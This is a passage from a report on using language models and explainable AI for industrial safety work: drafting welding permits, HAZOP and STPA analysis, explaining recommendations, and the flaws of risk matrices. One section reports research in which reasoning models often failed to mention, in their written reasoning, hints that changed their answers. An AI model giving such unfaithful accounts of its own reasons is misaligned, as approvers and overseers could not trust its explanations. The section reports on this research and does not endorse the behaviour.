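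The retrieval test compared six versions of the search on five work plans, with up to 25 documents per plan graded by hand for relevance. The best version combined search by meaning with keywords, titles and reordering. Of its top five documents for each plan, 92% were relevant, compared with 88% for a search on titles alone and 68% for plain similarity search. Each percentage is based on only 25 documents, so the best version found just one more relevant document than the title search, 23 compared with 22.

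Recall was 24%, mostly because it was measured on only the top five documents. The figures imply about 19 relevant documents per plan, so even if all five had been relevant, recall would have been only 26%. A bigger problem is that the graders saw only documents that at least one of the six versions had found. If all six missed a relevant report among the 65,107, the miss did not lower any version's recall.

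Das and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the quality of 20 finished reports out of five by comparing them with their work plans. The average marks were 5 for accuracy, 4 for clarity, 4 for usefulness, 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity. Das and colleagues take the accuracy mark to confirm that retrieval effectively prevents unsupported claims, but the test cannot establish this because a work plan cannot be used to check whether a report describes old incidents correctly. GPT-4 also came from the same company as the model that wrote the reports, and all five averages are whole numbers, which suggests that it gave nearly every report the same marks.

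The two low marks are more believable than the others, since this judge seems to have been lenient. Das and colleagues say the reports captured the major hazards but missed some subtle or site-specific ones. Planners most need help with those, because the major hazards are already on checklists. Das and colleagues leave measuring accuracy, agreement with experts and time saved to later work. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model in the same architecture might well do better.

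### HAZOP and STPA

A work plan covers one job, but process plants also analyse whole systems. Researchers have tried language models on two of the methods plants use for this.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers and operators looks for ways a process could depart from its design. In the usual routine, as the consultancy SynergenOG describes it, the team divides the process into sections called nodes and applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to quantities such as flow and pressure. Each combination is a deviation, and the team works out its causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action needed. At the refinery, "no flow" through a pump could mean that someone has closed a valve downstream. The pump would overheat, its seal could fail and hydrocarbon could escape, which might explain the smell. Ten nodes, five quantities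 and four guide words give up to 200 deviations, so companies want help.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at control instead. Its originator, Nancy Leveson, argued that many accidents in complex systems happen while every component works as designed, because the components interact unsafely. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then map who or what controls each part of the system. They examine each control action for four types of failure. For an order to stop welding, these would be:

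- nobody gives the order when gas appears
- somebody gives it at a dangerous moment, leaving a half-finished joint on a line that is about to go back into service
- the order comes too late
- somebody lifts it before the gas has cleared

Every unsafe control action then gets a constraint, such as a rule that welding may restart only after a fresh gas test.

### Tests with models from before 2025

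In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst discuss possible causes of hazards with ChatGPT, using three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that about 64% of the responses contained useful information. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for a car's automatic emergency brake and for a system that manages electricity demand. They thought ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but that with careful design it could outperform human experts. Siddique also reports a study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

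*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant of the older results for heavy industry. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard drawing of a plant's pipes, valves and instruments, and had each produce a full HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity (F1) to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity in wording is evidently a poor guide to validity here, since a worksheet can use the right terms and still link a cause to a consequence that the cause could not produce.

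Gemini generated the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the top of the validity range, only about 13 would be worth keeping, and an engineer would have to read all 34 to find them. Llama was the cheapest, at about one cent per worksheet, but the engineer's review time costs far more.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but if a team needs two minutes to check each row, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. Liang and Sin also note that few industrial HAZOP studies are available to test against, so they rely on comparisons between workflows and on expert opinion.

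Siddique cites another benchmark, *From hallucinations to hazards*, as showing significant variability across hazard categories, but doesn't name the industry or models, or give any scores. If the variability is in accuracy, a model with a good average score could still be very inaccurate in some categories.

### SAFARI and the self-validating STPA tool

Researchers have put newer models through harder tests, though mostly outside heavy industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 hazard assessments by certified engineers from car industry projects. All concern one malfunction, in which a vehicle produces unintended drive force. Given the road, weather, speeds and positions, a model has to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. A table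 in the car safety standard ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 on 1,000 of the cases. Another model scored the written descriptions from 0 to 1, and its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. HARNESS has no comparable check on its judge. With three solved examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing the causal chain behind the hazardous event was 0.20.

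The missing pieces were often details of the scene. In one case, the expert description had a car surging forward on a downhill road towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road instead and left out the distance, which affects whether the driver has time to react.

The models were also weak at rating risk. The best macro-F1 score in Wu and colleagues' tests was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over the safety levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made their errors more dangerous. The share of cases at levels A to C that they wrongly reduced to QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Plain accuracy can hide this kind of error because the cases are skewed towards QM, as it does with the refinery's rare gas releases.

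Refineries don't use ISO 26262, and a test of one car malfunction is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would rate a gas release. It is still worth checking whether a permit draft that names who could be hurt also explains how, because the precautions depend on the explanation.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes STPA software designed to prevent omissions. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of failure, and the language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. With four types of failure, three controllers with four actions each would produce 48 slots. This stops the model from skipping a type of failure, but the model still proposes the controllers, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

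The software then runs eight automatic checks that look for vague wording, compare cited standards with a reference list and reject claims such as "certification-ready". It withholds the shareable PDF until the errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

Tetteh and colleagues ran STPA on the tool itself and derived 29 principles for it, 21 of which govern the content of an analysis. They then wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. With the 21 principles in the prompt, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

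These scores measure how the tool behaves, and a tool that scores well can still miss hazards. Tetteh and colleagues also ran it on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The number of unsafe control actions it listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o, the oldest kind of model in this comparison, to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The count alone doesn't show whether the list of 183 is thorough or padded. DeepSeek-V3's answer broke off partway in eight slots, and the software recorded these as "not applicable". An engineer who did not read the log could mistake a failed answer for a judgement that no hazard existed.

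### Errors in a draft

The errors that matter most on an industrial site fall into five categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Industrial example |
|---|---|
| Missed hazard | Steelworks maintenance beneath a blast-furnace gas main: the draft lists falls and hot surfaces but not carbon monoxide |
| Invented rule or reading | Refinery welding: the draft gives a gas reading of zero, but nobody has taken one |
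| Superseded procedure | Repairs to an acid line at a chemical plant: the draft accepts one closed valve, but the current procedure requires two with a vent between them |
| Precaution that creates another hazard | Welding inside a storage tank: the draft proposes filling the tank with nitrogen to prevent a fire, which could suffocate the welder |
| Generic reminder where an engineering control is needed | Reversing trucks at a mine: the draft tells workers to stay alert, but a barrier could keep them apart |

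Language models can miss a hazard when no single sensor reading looks alarming. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) reports tests of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios. The models were almost perfect when one reading exceeded its limit, but none produced a precautionary warning when several readings were raised and each was below its limit. An example of such a combination is a little gas near a welder who is about to start work. Some of these models are old or small, and an explicit rule for combined readings might fix the problem, but a site would first have to recognise that it needed one.

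Language models can invent readings because they generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. A welding permit normally contains a gas reading, so a model is likely to write a plausible number even if nobody has measured the gas. Models can also misread real documents. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested how accurately four models extracted information from safety data sheets, which list the dangers of a chemical. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 84%. All four models are now old, but such mistakes can still be dangerous. If a draft overstates a liquid's flash point, the temperature above which its vapour can ignite, a flammable liquid may look safe to weld near.

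A citation can be wrong even when the cited paper exists. Siddique credits the HAZOP figures of 19% to 37% to Qi and colleagues, but their study was about STPA. A program that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed this error.

Similarity search may rank a superseded procedure above the current one, because the two versions may differ by only one sentence and have almost identical vectors. To prevent this, the system should record each document's status and effective date, and exclude withdrawn versions before the search begins. Old incident reports need different treatment, because a report of a fire in 1992 can still show what might go wrong, even if its precautions follow rules that no longer apply.

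Precautions that introduce new hazards often look sensible in their own row of the worksheet. Those hazards become apparent only when someone treats the precaution as a change to the job and asks what could go wrong as a result. Even the refinery's modest recommendation needs this check, because a portable monitor that isn't certified for flammable atmospheres could ignite the gas.

Generic reminders are at the lower end of the hierarchy of controls. Lee and colleagues found that the safeguards in their HAZOP worksheets were heavily biased towards procedures. Tetteh and colleagues' software flags words such as "adequate" and "timely", which makes drafts more precise but does not replace procedures with controls higher in the hierarchy. For example, it would accept an instruction to check the mirrors every ten seconds, even though this does not separate people from trucks.

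### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder for an approver to catch than false statements, because a false statement is there to be checked. An approver who sees a false gas reading of zero can ask who took it and when. But if the draft omits a drain beside the weld that could carry vapour from another unit, the approver has to think of the drain unaided, and someone who could reliably do that for every hazard would have little need for the draft.

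Suppose a job has ten hazards, and the draft lists eight of them plus one that doesn't exist. A careful reviewer checks all nine items and deletes the false one. This raises precision from 89% to 100% and makes the draft look better, but recall stays at 80% because two hazards are still missing.

Siddique adds, in a theoretical paper, that reviewers tend to spend their time checking what is on the page, because that task is limited and shows visible progress, while a search for what is missing has no obvious end. Reviewers also have no definitive answer to check against, because experienced engineers will analyse the same system in different ways and nobody can confirm before a plant runs that an analysis has found everything.

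A second list, written independently, gives the reviewer something to compare. It also allows a rough estimate of what both lists have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both

If the refinery's team lists eight real hazards, the model lists nine and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 9 ÷ 6 = 12. The two lists together contain 11, so about one hazard is probably missing. The true total is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes the lists are independent, and people and models tend to find the same obvious hazards. The team also has to finish its list before seeing the model's, because an AI draft can narrow what analysts consider.

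### Rules and encoded knowledge

Language models are not the only way to produce a recommendation. A rule-based check applies conditions that people have written in advance. For the welding permit, one rule would be enough to produce half of the recommendation:

if the job is hot work and the test of a nearby gas detector is overdue, require a portable monitor

This rule gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run and is easy for an auditor to read. It also fails in predictable ways. It cannot use the phrase "rotten eggs by the pump" unless someone has coded it into a database field, and it cannot respond to a hazard that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Someone has to update it whenever the procedure changes. A large site could have thousands of such rules, and some will conflict.

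Companies can also encode expert knowledge as a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by named relationships. The refinery's graph might record that a pump contains naphtha, that it stands in a certain bay and that a certain detector covers that bay. Software can then follow the links to find every source of flammable vapour near the weld, even if no document mentions the pump and the weld together. JPT's *Approach to Risk Management Uses Knowledge-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a graph of this kind, used for HAZOP and similar studies at a major oil and gas company, that both engineers and programmers can read. Experts must spend time building the graph and correcting it after every change to the plant. If it still shows a detector in its old position, it is worse than having no graph, because people will trust it.

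Language models can read smell reports in any wording and draft hazards and control measures for jobs that no rule covers. They also need far less preparation than rule-based systems. But the site has to check every draft, and the same request can produce a different list of hazards after the model changes.

In SAFARI, Wu and colleagues compared language models with a small set of rules for the car cases, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules scored 0.171 on the final safety level, below GPT-5.5's 0.261 but above 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They beat 12 of the 18 on severity but scored below all 18 on exposure. A company testing a language model could learn a lot by first running a few simple rules on the same cases.

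The methods also work in combination. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* describes a system for robot workplaces. Its several versions include one that uses only document retrieval and one that adds a knowledge graph made from safety standards. The oil industry is also interested in both approaches. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' conference programme, *Safety* (2026), includes a Baker Hughes talk on using generative AI to draft risk assessments. Its reserve list has a paper from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, on "deterministic" assurance of permits to work.

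A sensible approach to the welding permit would use the maintenance database to establish that the test is 12 days overdue and a rule to require the portable monitor. The language model would read the three smell reports and suggest where the vapour might be coming from. If its suggestion is wrong, the refinery loses some time looking in the wrong place, but the monitor is still beside the weld because the rule requires it.

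## How a recommendation is explained

The refinery approver has to judge the advice to postpone the weld, perhaps with a dozen other permits waiting. An explanation can help by giving the approver facts to check, or it can just make the advice more convincing. Here are two invented explanations of the same recommendation.

| Poor | Better |
|---|---|
| High risk (80%). Top factors: smell reports +2.05, detector test overdue +0.85. Postpone the job and take suitable precautions. | Postpone the weld until someone has tested gas detector 14, and put a portable monitor beside the welder. The test is 12 days overdue (maintenance database, 06:00 today). Workers have reported a hydrocarbon smell near the pump three times since Monday. If the pump is leaking, vapour could reach the arc and ignite, and a faulty detector would give no alarm. About 3 in 100 permits like this lead to a gas release, but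 this estimate rests on few past releases. Nobody has found the source of the smell, and there is no gas reading from today. A passed test would end the postponement. A confirmed leak would extend it. |

The poor version is almost impossible to check because the 80% is the model's recall, not the chance of a release, and the two factors have no units.

The better version gives the facts and their age, how harm would occur, the barrier affected, the uncertainty, what information is missing and what would change the advice. The time on the database entry matters because a technician may have tested the detector at 07:00. Approvers can use the description of how harm would occur to apply knowledge that the system lacks. For example, someone who knows that the crew drained the pump yesterday can work out that the smell may be coming from somewhere else.

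Users in other fields have asked for some of the same things. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts complained that they had no information about the uncertainty of the prediction or the reliability of the explanation. In its guidebook *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the EXPLAIN Project, an industrial research consortium, recommends showing operators how uncertain forecasts are. Norwegian rules also require this. But when the consortium tested a dashboard for a mineral processing plant, some users struggled with the shaded band that represented uncertainty. A count such as "3 in 100" may be easier to understand.

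An explanation should begin with the recommendation. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) reports that users of a manufacturing system preferred a short summary followed by optional detail, and that unexplained technical terms confused some workers.

### Readable models and Shapley values

Some models are simple enough for people to follow the calculation directly. The refinery's logistic regression is one, since anyone with a calculator can reproduce the 3.1% from the average permit's odds and two factors. Few people could follow a model with 200 inputs. The weights can also be unstable when inputs rise and fall together. If overdue tests and overdue repairs usually occur in the same units, retraining the model on slightly different records can shift weight from one to the other while barely changing the scores.

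A neural network has no such factors to read, so developers apply a separate tool after training. The best-known tools use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are the score. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The set contains |S| inputs, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the score, and the first is the weight of that amount in the average.

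With two inputs there are only four scores to calculate:

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.2% |
| Overdue test only | 0.4% |
| Smell reports only | 1.6% |
| Both | 3.1% |

Each input has two possible additions, and each addition has a weight of one half:

overdue test = ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (3.1 − 1.6) = 0.85 percentage points

smell reports = ½ × (1.6 − 0.2) + ½ × (3.1 − 0.4) = 2.05 percentage points

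These are the unexplained numbers in the poor explanation. They add up to 2.9 points, which is exactly the gap between the average permit and this one. This property makes Shapley values attractive, but the averaging hides how much the effect of the overdue test depends on smell reports. The test adds only 0.2 points when there are no smell reports and 1.5 points when there are, and 0.85 is the average of the two.

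Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so software usually approximates the calculation. It also has to replace the inputs left out of each set, often with data from other permits, and this can produce jobs that could never exist. The same weld could also get quite different values if it is compared with other welding permits instead of all permits.

Even a correct attribution may be of little use on site. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes that data scientists can interpret such attributions but operators can rarely act on them. It gives the example of a fatigue monitor whose main predictors were maximum heart rate and the angular velocity of a chest sensor. A supervisor can't tell from these whether to change somebody's shift.

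### Why attribution is not causation

An attribution describes what moved the score. It doesn't show what would make the job safer, although people easily read it that way.

Suppose that 2,500 of the refinery's 10,000 permits are for night work. Jobs that open up pipework make up 30% of the night permits but only 5% of the day permits. These jobs lead to a release 1% of the time and all other jobs 0.1% of the time, at any hour. The release rates are then:

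night = 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 0.37%

day = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.145%

Night permits are about 2.6 times as likely as day permits to lead to a release, even though darkness has no effect. If the model has no input for the type of job, it will score night work as riskier, and a Shapley tool will correctly show that "night shift" raised the score. A planner who then moves a pipe-opening job to the daytime will lower its score, but its chance of a release will still be 1%. The move could even increase the harm from a release, because more people are usually on site during the day.

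Comparing similar jobs would reveal the mistake here, since pipe-opening jobs have the same release rate on both shifts. In a real plant some difference would probably remain, because tiredness and poor lighting cause errors. Planners also choose which jobs to do at night, often for reasons that aren't recorded, so the records alone may not show how much of the difference is due to night work.

The overdue detector test raises a similar problem, since it may be a sign of poor maintenance but doesn't cause leaks. If the detector passed its test, the weld's score would fall from 3.1% to 1.6%, but a leak would be just as likely. It would therefore be wrong to recommend the test as a way to halve the chance of a leak. The test is still worth recommending because it helps ensure a reliable warning if gas escapes, a benefit the score leaves out because it covers only the chance of a release.

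The EXPLAIN Project guidebook identifies feature importance as a source of friction with operators, because they think in terms of cause and effect while feature importance often reflects correlation. When an operator disagrees with an explanation for this reason, the operator will often be right.

### Counterfactuals and source records

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the refinery flags every permit above 2%. The software would not have flagged the weld if the detector test had been up to date (1.6%) or if nobody had reported a smell (0.4%). Both explanations are true of the model, but the first suggests a useful action, while the only way to act on the second is to stop reporting smells. Developers should therefore limit counterfactuals to changes that people can and should make. Counterfactuals describe the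 model and not the plant, so they can mislead about causes in the same way as attributions.

People may find counterfactuals useful without liking them. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment on software that predicts the outcomes of business processes. Counterfactuals improved task performance but did worse on satisfaction and simplicity.

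Links to source records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how the model works. An approver can open the detector's test record and see whether a technician has updated it since 06:00. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations can increase reliance on a language model's answers, while sources help users reject the wrong ones. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), summarizing work by Kim and colleagues, notes that few people look at the evidence behind the links. Showing the important line of the record on the permit screen would save the approver a click. A link also proves only that the record exists, and the model may have ignored it.

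### A language model's account of its own reasons

Asking a language model why it recommended something is the easiest way to get an explanation, but that explanation is also the hardest kind to trust. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations because they learn from text in which people give sensible reasons for things, but this training does not guarantee that the explanations are faithful.

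Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, and newer ones may reveal such influences more reliably, but a company would have to test that on its own system.

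The tone of an explanation is also an unreliable guide to the grounds for a recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make predictions for the same cases with neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. On one set of 58 cases, 56 predictions were the same under all three instructions. The explanations became more forceful, but the model had no better grounds for its predictions.

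Some developers give a language model the Shapley values to turn into a story. Marusich and colleagues cite a study in which general users found such stories more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases. Users also understood the model better, but that didn't change how often they agreed with it. Basing the story on Shapley values is more faithful than asking the model to recall its reasons, but the story will tend to include the word "because", which turns a value such as "night shift +0.3" into a claim about the dangers of working at night.

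A wrong explanation can do damage even when the advice is right. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, paired correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up flawed reasoning that still affected them after the AI's help ended. An approver who keeps reading that night work causes leaks may carry that belief into decisions made without AI.

The refinery could test whether the explanation is faithful by removing the three smell reports and running the system again. If the recommendation and its urgency don't change, the smell reports were not the reason, even if the explanation cites them. A better approach is to build the explanation from the parts of the system that produced the recommendation. The software can print the database entry for the overdue test and the rule that requires the portable monitor. The language model would then explain only its suggested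 source of the vapour, which the software should label as a guess.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Safety software vendors often present explanations as a safeguard. In the British Safety Council's interview *High-stakes AI*, a scientist at the vendor VelocityEHS argues that workers' lives may depend on understanding the reasons behind AI recommendations. The scientist gives no evidence for this, and the experiments provide only limited support.

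The usual starting point is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study of 1,626 people on three tasks. In two they judged whether a review was positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People with AI help did better than either the AI or people working alone. But adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence display alone and 88% when an explanation of the AI's top prediction was added. Explanations tended to make people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out the extra correct answers.

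Later work has mostly confirmed that the average benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance over AI advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations. A random person given explanations would therefore outperform a random person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference.

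Fluent explanations from language models have not obviously changed this. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict incomes or exam results with GPT-4o's help. Explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, whatever their tone, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall performance improved, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

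Extra agreement helps only if the advice is right often enough. If both of those changes are taken at face value, explanations would improve results whenever the AI was right more than about a third of the time. Only 3.1% of the refinery's flags precede a real release, so an explanation that just made approvers more likely to agree would mostly increase their agreement with false alarms.

Some experiments, including the best one from industry, have found large benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products, for a total of 9,600 inspections. Every worker saw an AI quality score, and one group also saw a heatmap showing where the suspected defect was. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for good and defective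 products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for the others, and were no slower.

The same researchers ran a similar test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, 50.8% instead of 57.7%. One possible reason for the difference is that the factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, while the radiologists had no such reference and so found a heatmap over healthy tissue harder to dismiss.

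Explanations may also help with LSAT questions, because a reader can check the argument against the text. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 48.5% accurate with only the AI's prediction and 72.5% accurate with a language model's explanation. The published figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60% of the time, so people outperformed it only when they had explanations. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found no such gain on LSAT questions with explanations of at most two sentences, so being able to check the argument can't be the only reason for the gain.

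Practice with feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing human-AI teams with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Teams that had explanations but never learned the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse. Teams that had both explanations and feedback did 0.30 better, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. These results come from different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told participants after each case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy in either experiment.

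A permit approver gets much less feedback than that, because nobody finds out whether a postponed weld would have caused a fire. The refinery could at least tell the approver whether the detector passed its test and whether anyone found a leak.

None of these experiments involved permits. The closest setting is the simulated process control room in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), where an AI support system improved operators' performance and reduced their workload. It also appeared to reduce their awareness of the situation as they came to depend on its guidance. The study tested the system as a whole, so it can't show what the explanations contributed.

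### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. A separate explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, the company could discard the model and use the explanation. If an explanation matches the model on 90% of permits, it is wrong about one permit in ten, and the approver doesn't know which one. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible on tables of data with meaningful columns.

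However, readable models are much harder to build for images and free text, and the Siemens heatmaps show that explaining a complex model after the fact can work very well. The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, good evidence that a system is accurate matters more than knowing how it works.

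A readable model may not help people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

For the refinery's risk score, Rudin's argument is stronger than London's. Permit records are mostly tables, and 20 releases a year are too few for a complex model to learn much that a simple one would miss. With so few releases, London's alternative of establishing the score's accuracy would take years, and for major accidents it would never be possible. Complex models are still the right choice for reading smell reports and camera images, where a person can check the result against the original report or image.

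But a readable model can be as wrong about causes as any other. A logistic regression trained without data on the type of job would show that night work multiplies the odds of a release by 2.6, and the planner would still move the job to the daytime without reducing the risk.

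## How a recommendation is rated for risk

Once the approver understands the reasons for postponing the weld, the refinery still has to decide how much checking the advice needs. Following a recommendation can create a danger quite different from the one it addresses, so the severity of the original hazard is not a sufficient guide, even though a fire can kill several people and a stumble usually doesn't.

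### Two ratings for one recommendation

The recommendation rating covers the harm from acting on wrong advice, so two recommendations with the same hazard rating can have different recommendation ratings. Suppose an AI system at a refinery recommends postponing a weld. It also recommends bypassing a gas alarm elsewhere in the unit, because the alarm keeps sounding for no reason and distracts the control room. Both recommendations concern a possible fire, so they have the same hazard rating. Bypassing the alarm has the higher recommendation rating because, if that advice is wrong, gas could reach a spark without any alarm sounding, while postponing the weld unnecessarily usually loses a day's work.

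| Recommendation | Hazard rating | Recommendation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the weld until someone has tested the detector | High (fire) | Low (usually a lost day) |
| Bypass a gas alarm that keeps sounding falsely | High (operators miss a real leak) | High (a leak with no alarm) |
| Put non-slip tape on a step | Low (a fall) | Low (wasted tape) |
| Clear a walkway by moving drums of acid next to the bleach | Low (a fall) | High (chlorine gas) |

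The drums example shows why one rating isn't enough. A company that rated only the hazard would treat this advice as housekeeping and might let a supervisor approve it from a phone.

Using two ratings is an analytical proposal, not an established practice. The nearest published support is *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for the Norwegian regulator, Havtil. It concludes that the potential of AI output to cause a major accident depends on what people use the output for, whether they can detect a problem independently and whether they have time to respond. A hazard rating does not include these three factors.

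The error rate alone is a poor guide to a recommendation's risk. About 97% of the refinery's flags are false alarms, so if a postponement costs £20,000, false alarms waste an average of about £19,400 per flag. Advice to bypass alarms might be wrong only 5% of the time. But if half of those errors go uncaught and each uncaught error costs an average of £2 million, the expected cost is £50,000 per recommendation. The bypass advice therefore needs more checking, even though it is wrong less often.

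### The risk matrix and its flaws

Companies usually produce a hazard rating with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. The American Petroleum Institute, Norway's NORSOK standards and the international body ISO all recommend matrices, according to JPT's *Risk management*. A site could use the same matrix for the recommendation rating, but any flaw in the matrix would then affect both ratings.

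*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rank risks wrongly even when every risk is in the correct cell. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) set out Cox's simplest case, a two-by-two grid of probability and loss. In this example, probability counts as high above 0.5 a year, and loss above £500,000. A risk that is low on both scales is rated low, one that is high on both is rated high, and any other is rated medium.

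| | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.40 | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| Risk B | 0.10 | £650,000 | £65,000 | Medium |

The matrix puts B first, although A is more than twice as large. Both risks satisfy Cox's condition that frequency and severity trade off along a straight line, here:

frequency = 0.75 − severity (in £ millions)

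On this line, the expected loss is above £125,000 a year for every risk in the low cell and below £125,000 for every risk in the medium cells. Whenever the matrix rates two of these risks differently, it puts them in the wrong order, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

Milder errors can occur even if frequency and severity are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of the proof. The worst errors occur only if severe events are rarer than minor ones. This is true of refineries, and Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in most places where people use matrices, because risk managers work to make severe events rare.

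Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on real data, the risks of 12 infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. But it was very coarse, with the largest risk in the low category about 1,000 times the smallest. They got a wrong ranking only after adding invented infections that followed the same negative trend. They recommend that matrices "inform, but not drive" decisions. The ranking of the real infections was probably correct because most categories covered values ten times those of the category before. On such scales, risks with equal expected losses lie along a diagonal, and a designer can colour the cells to match.

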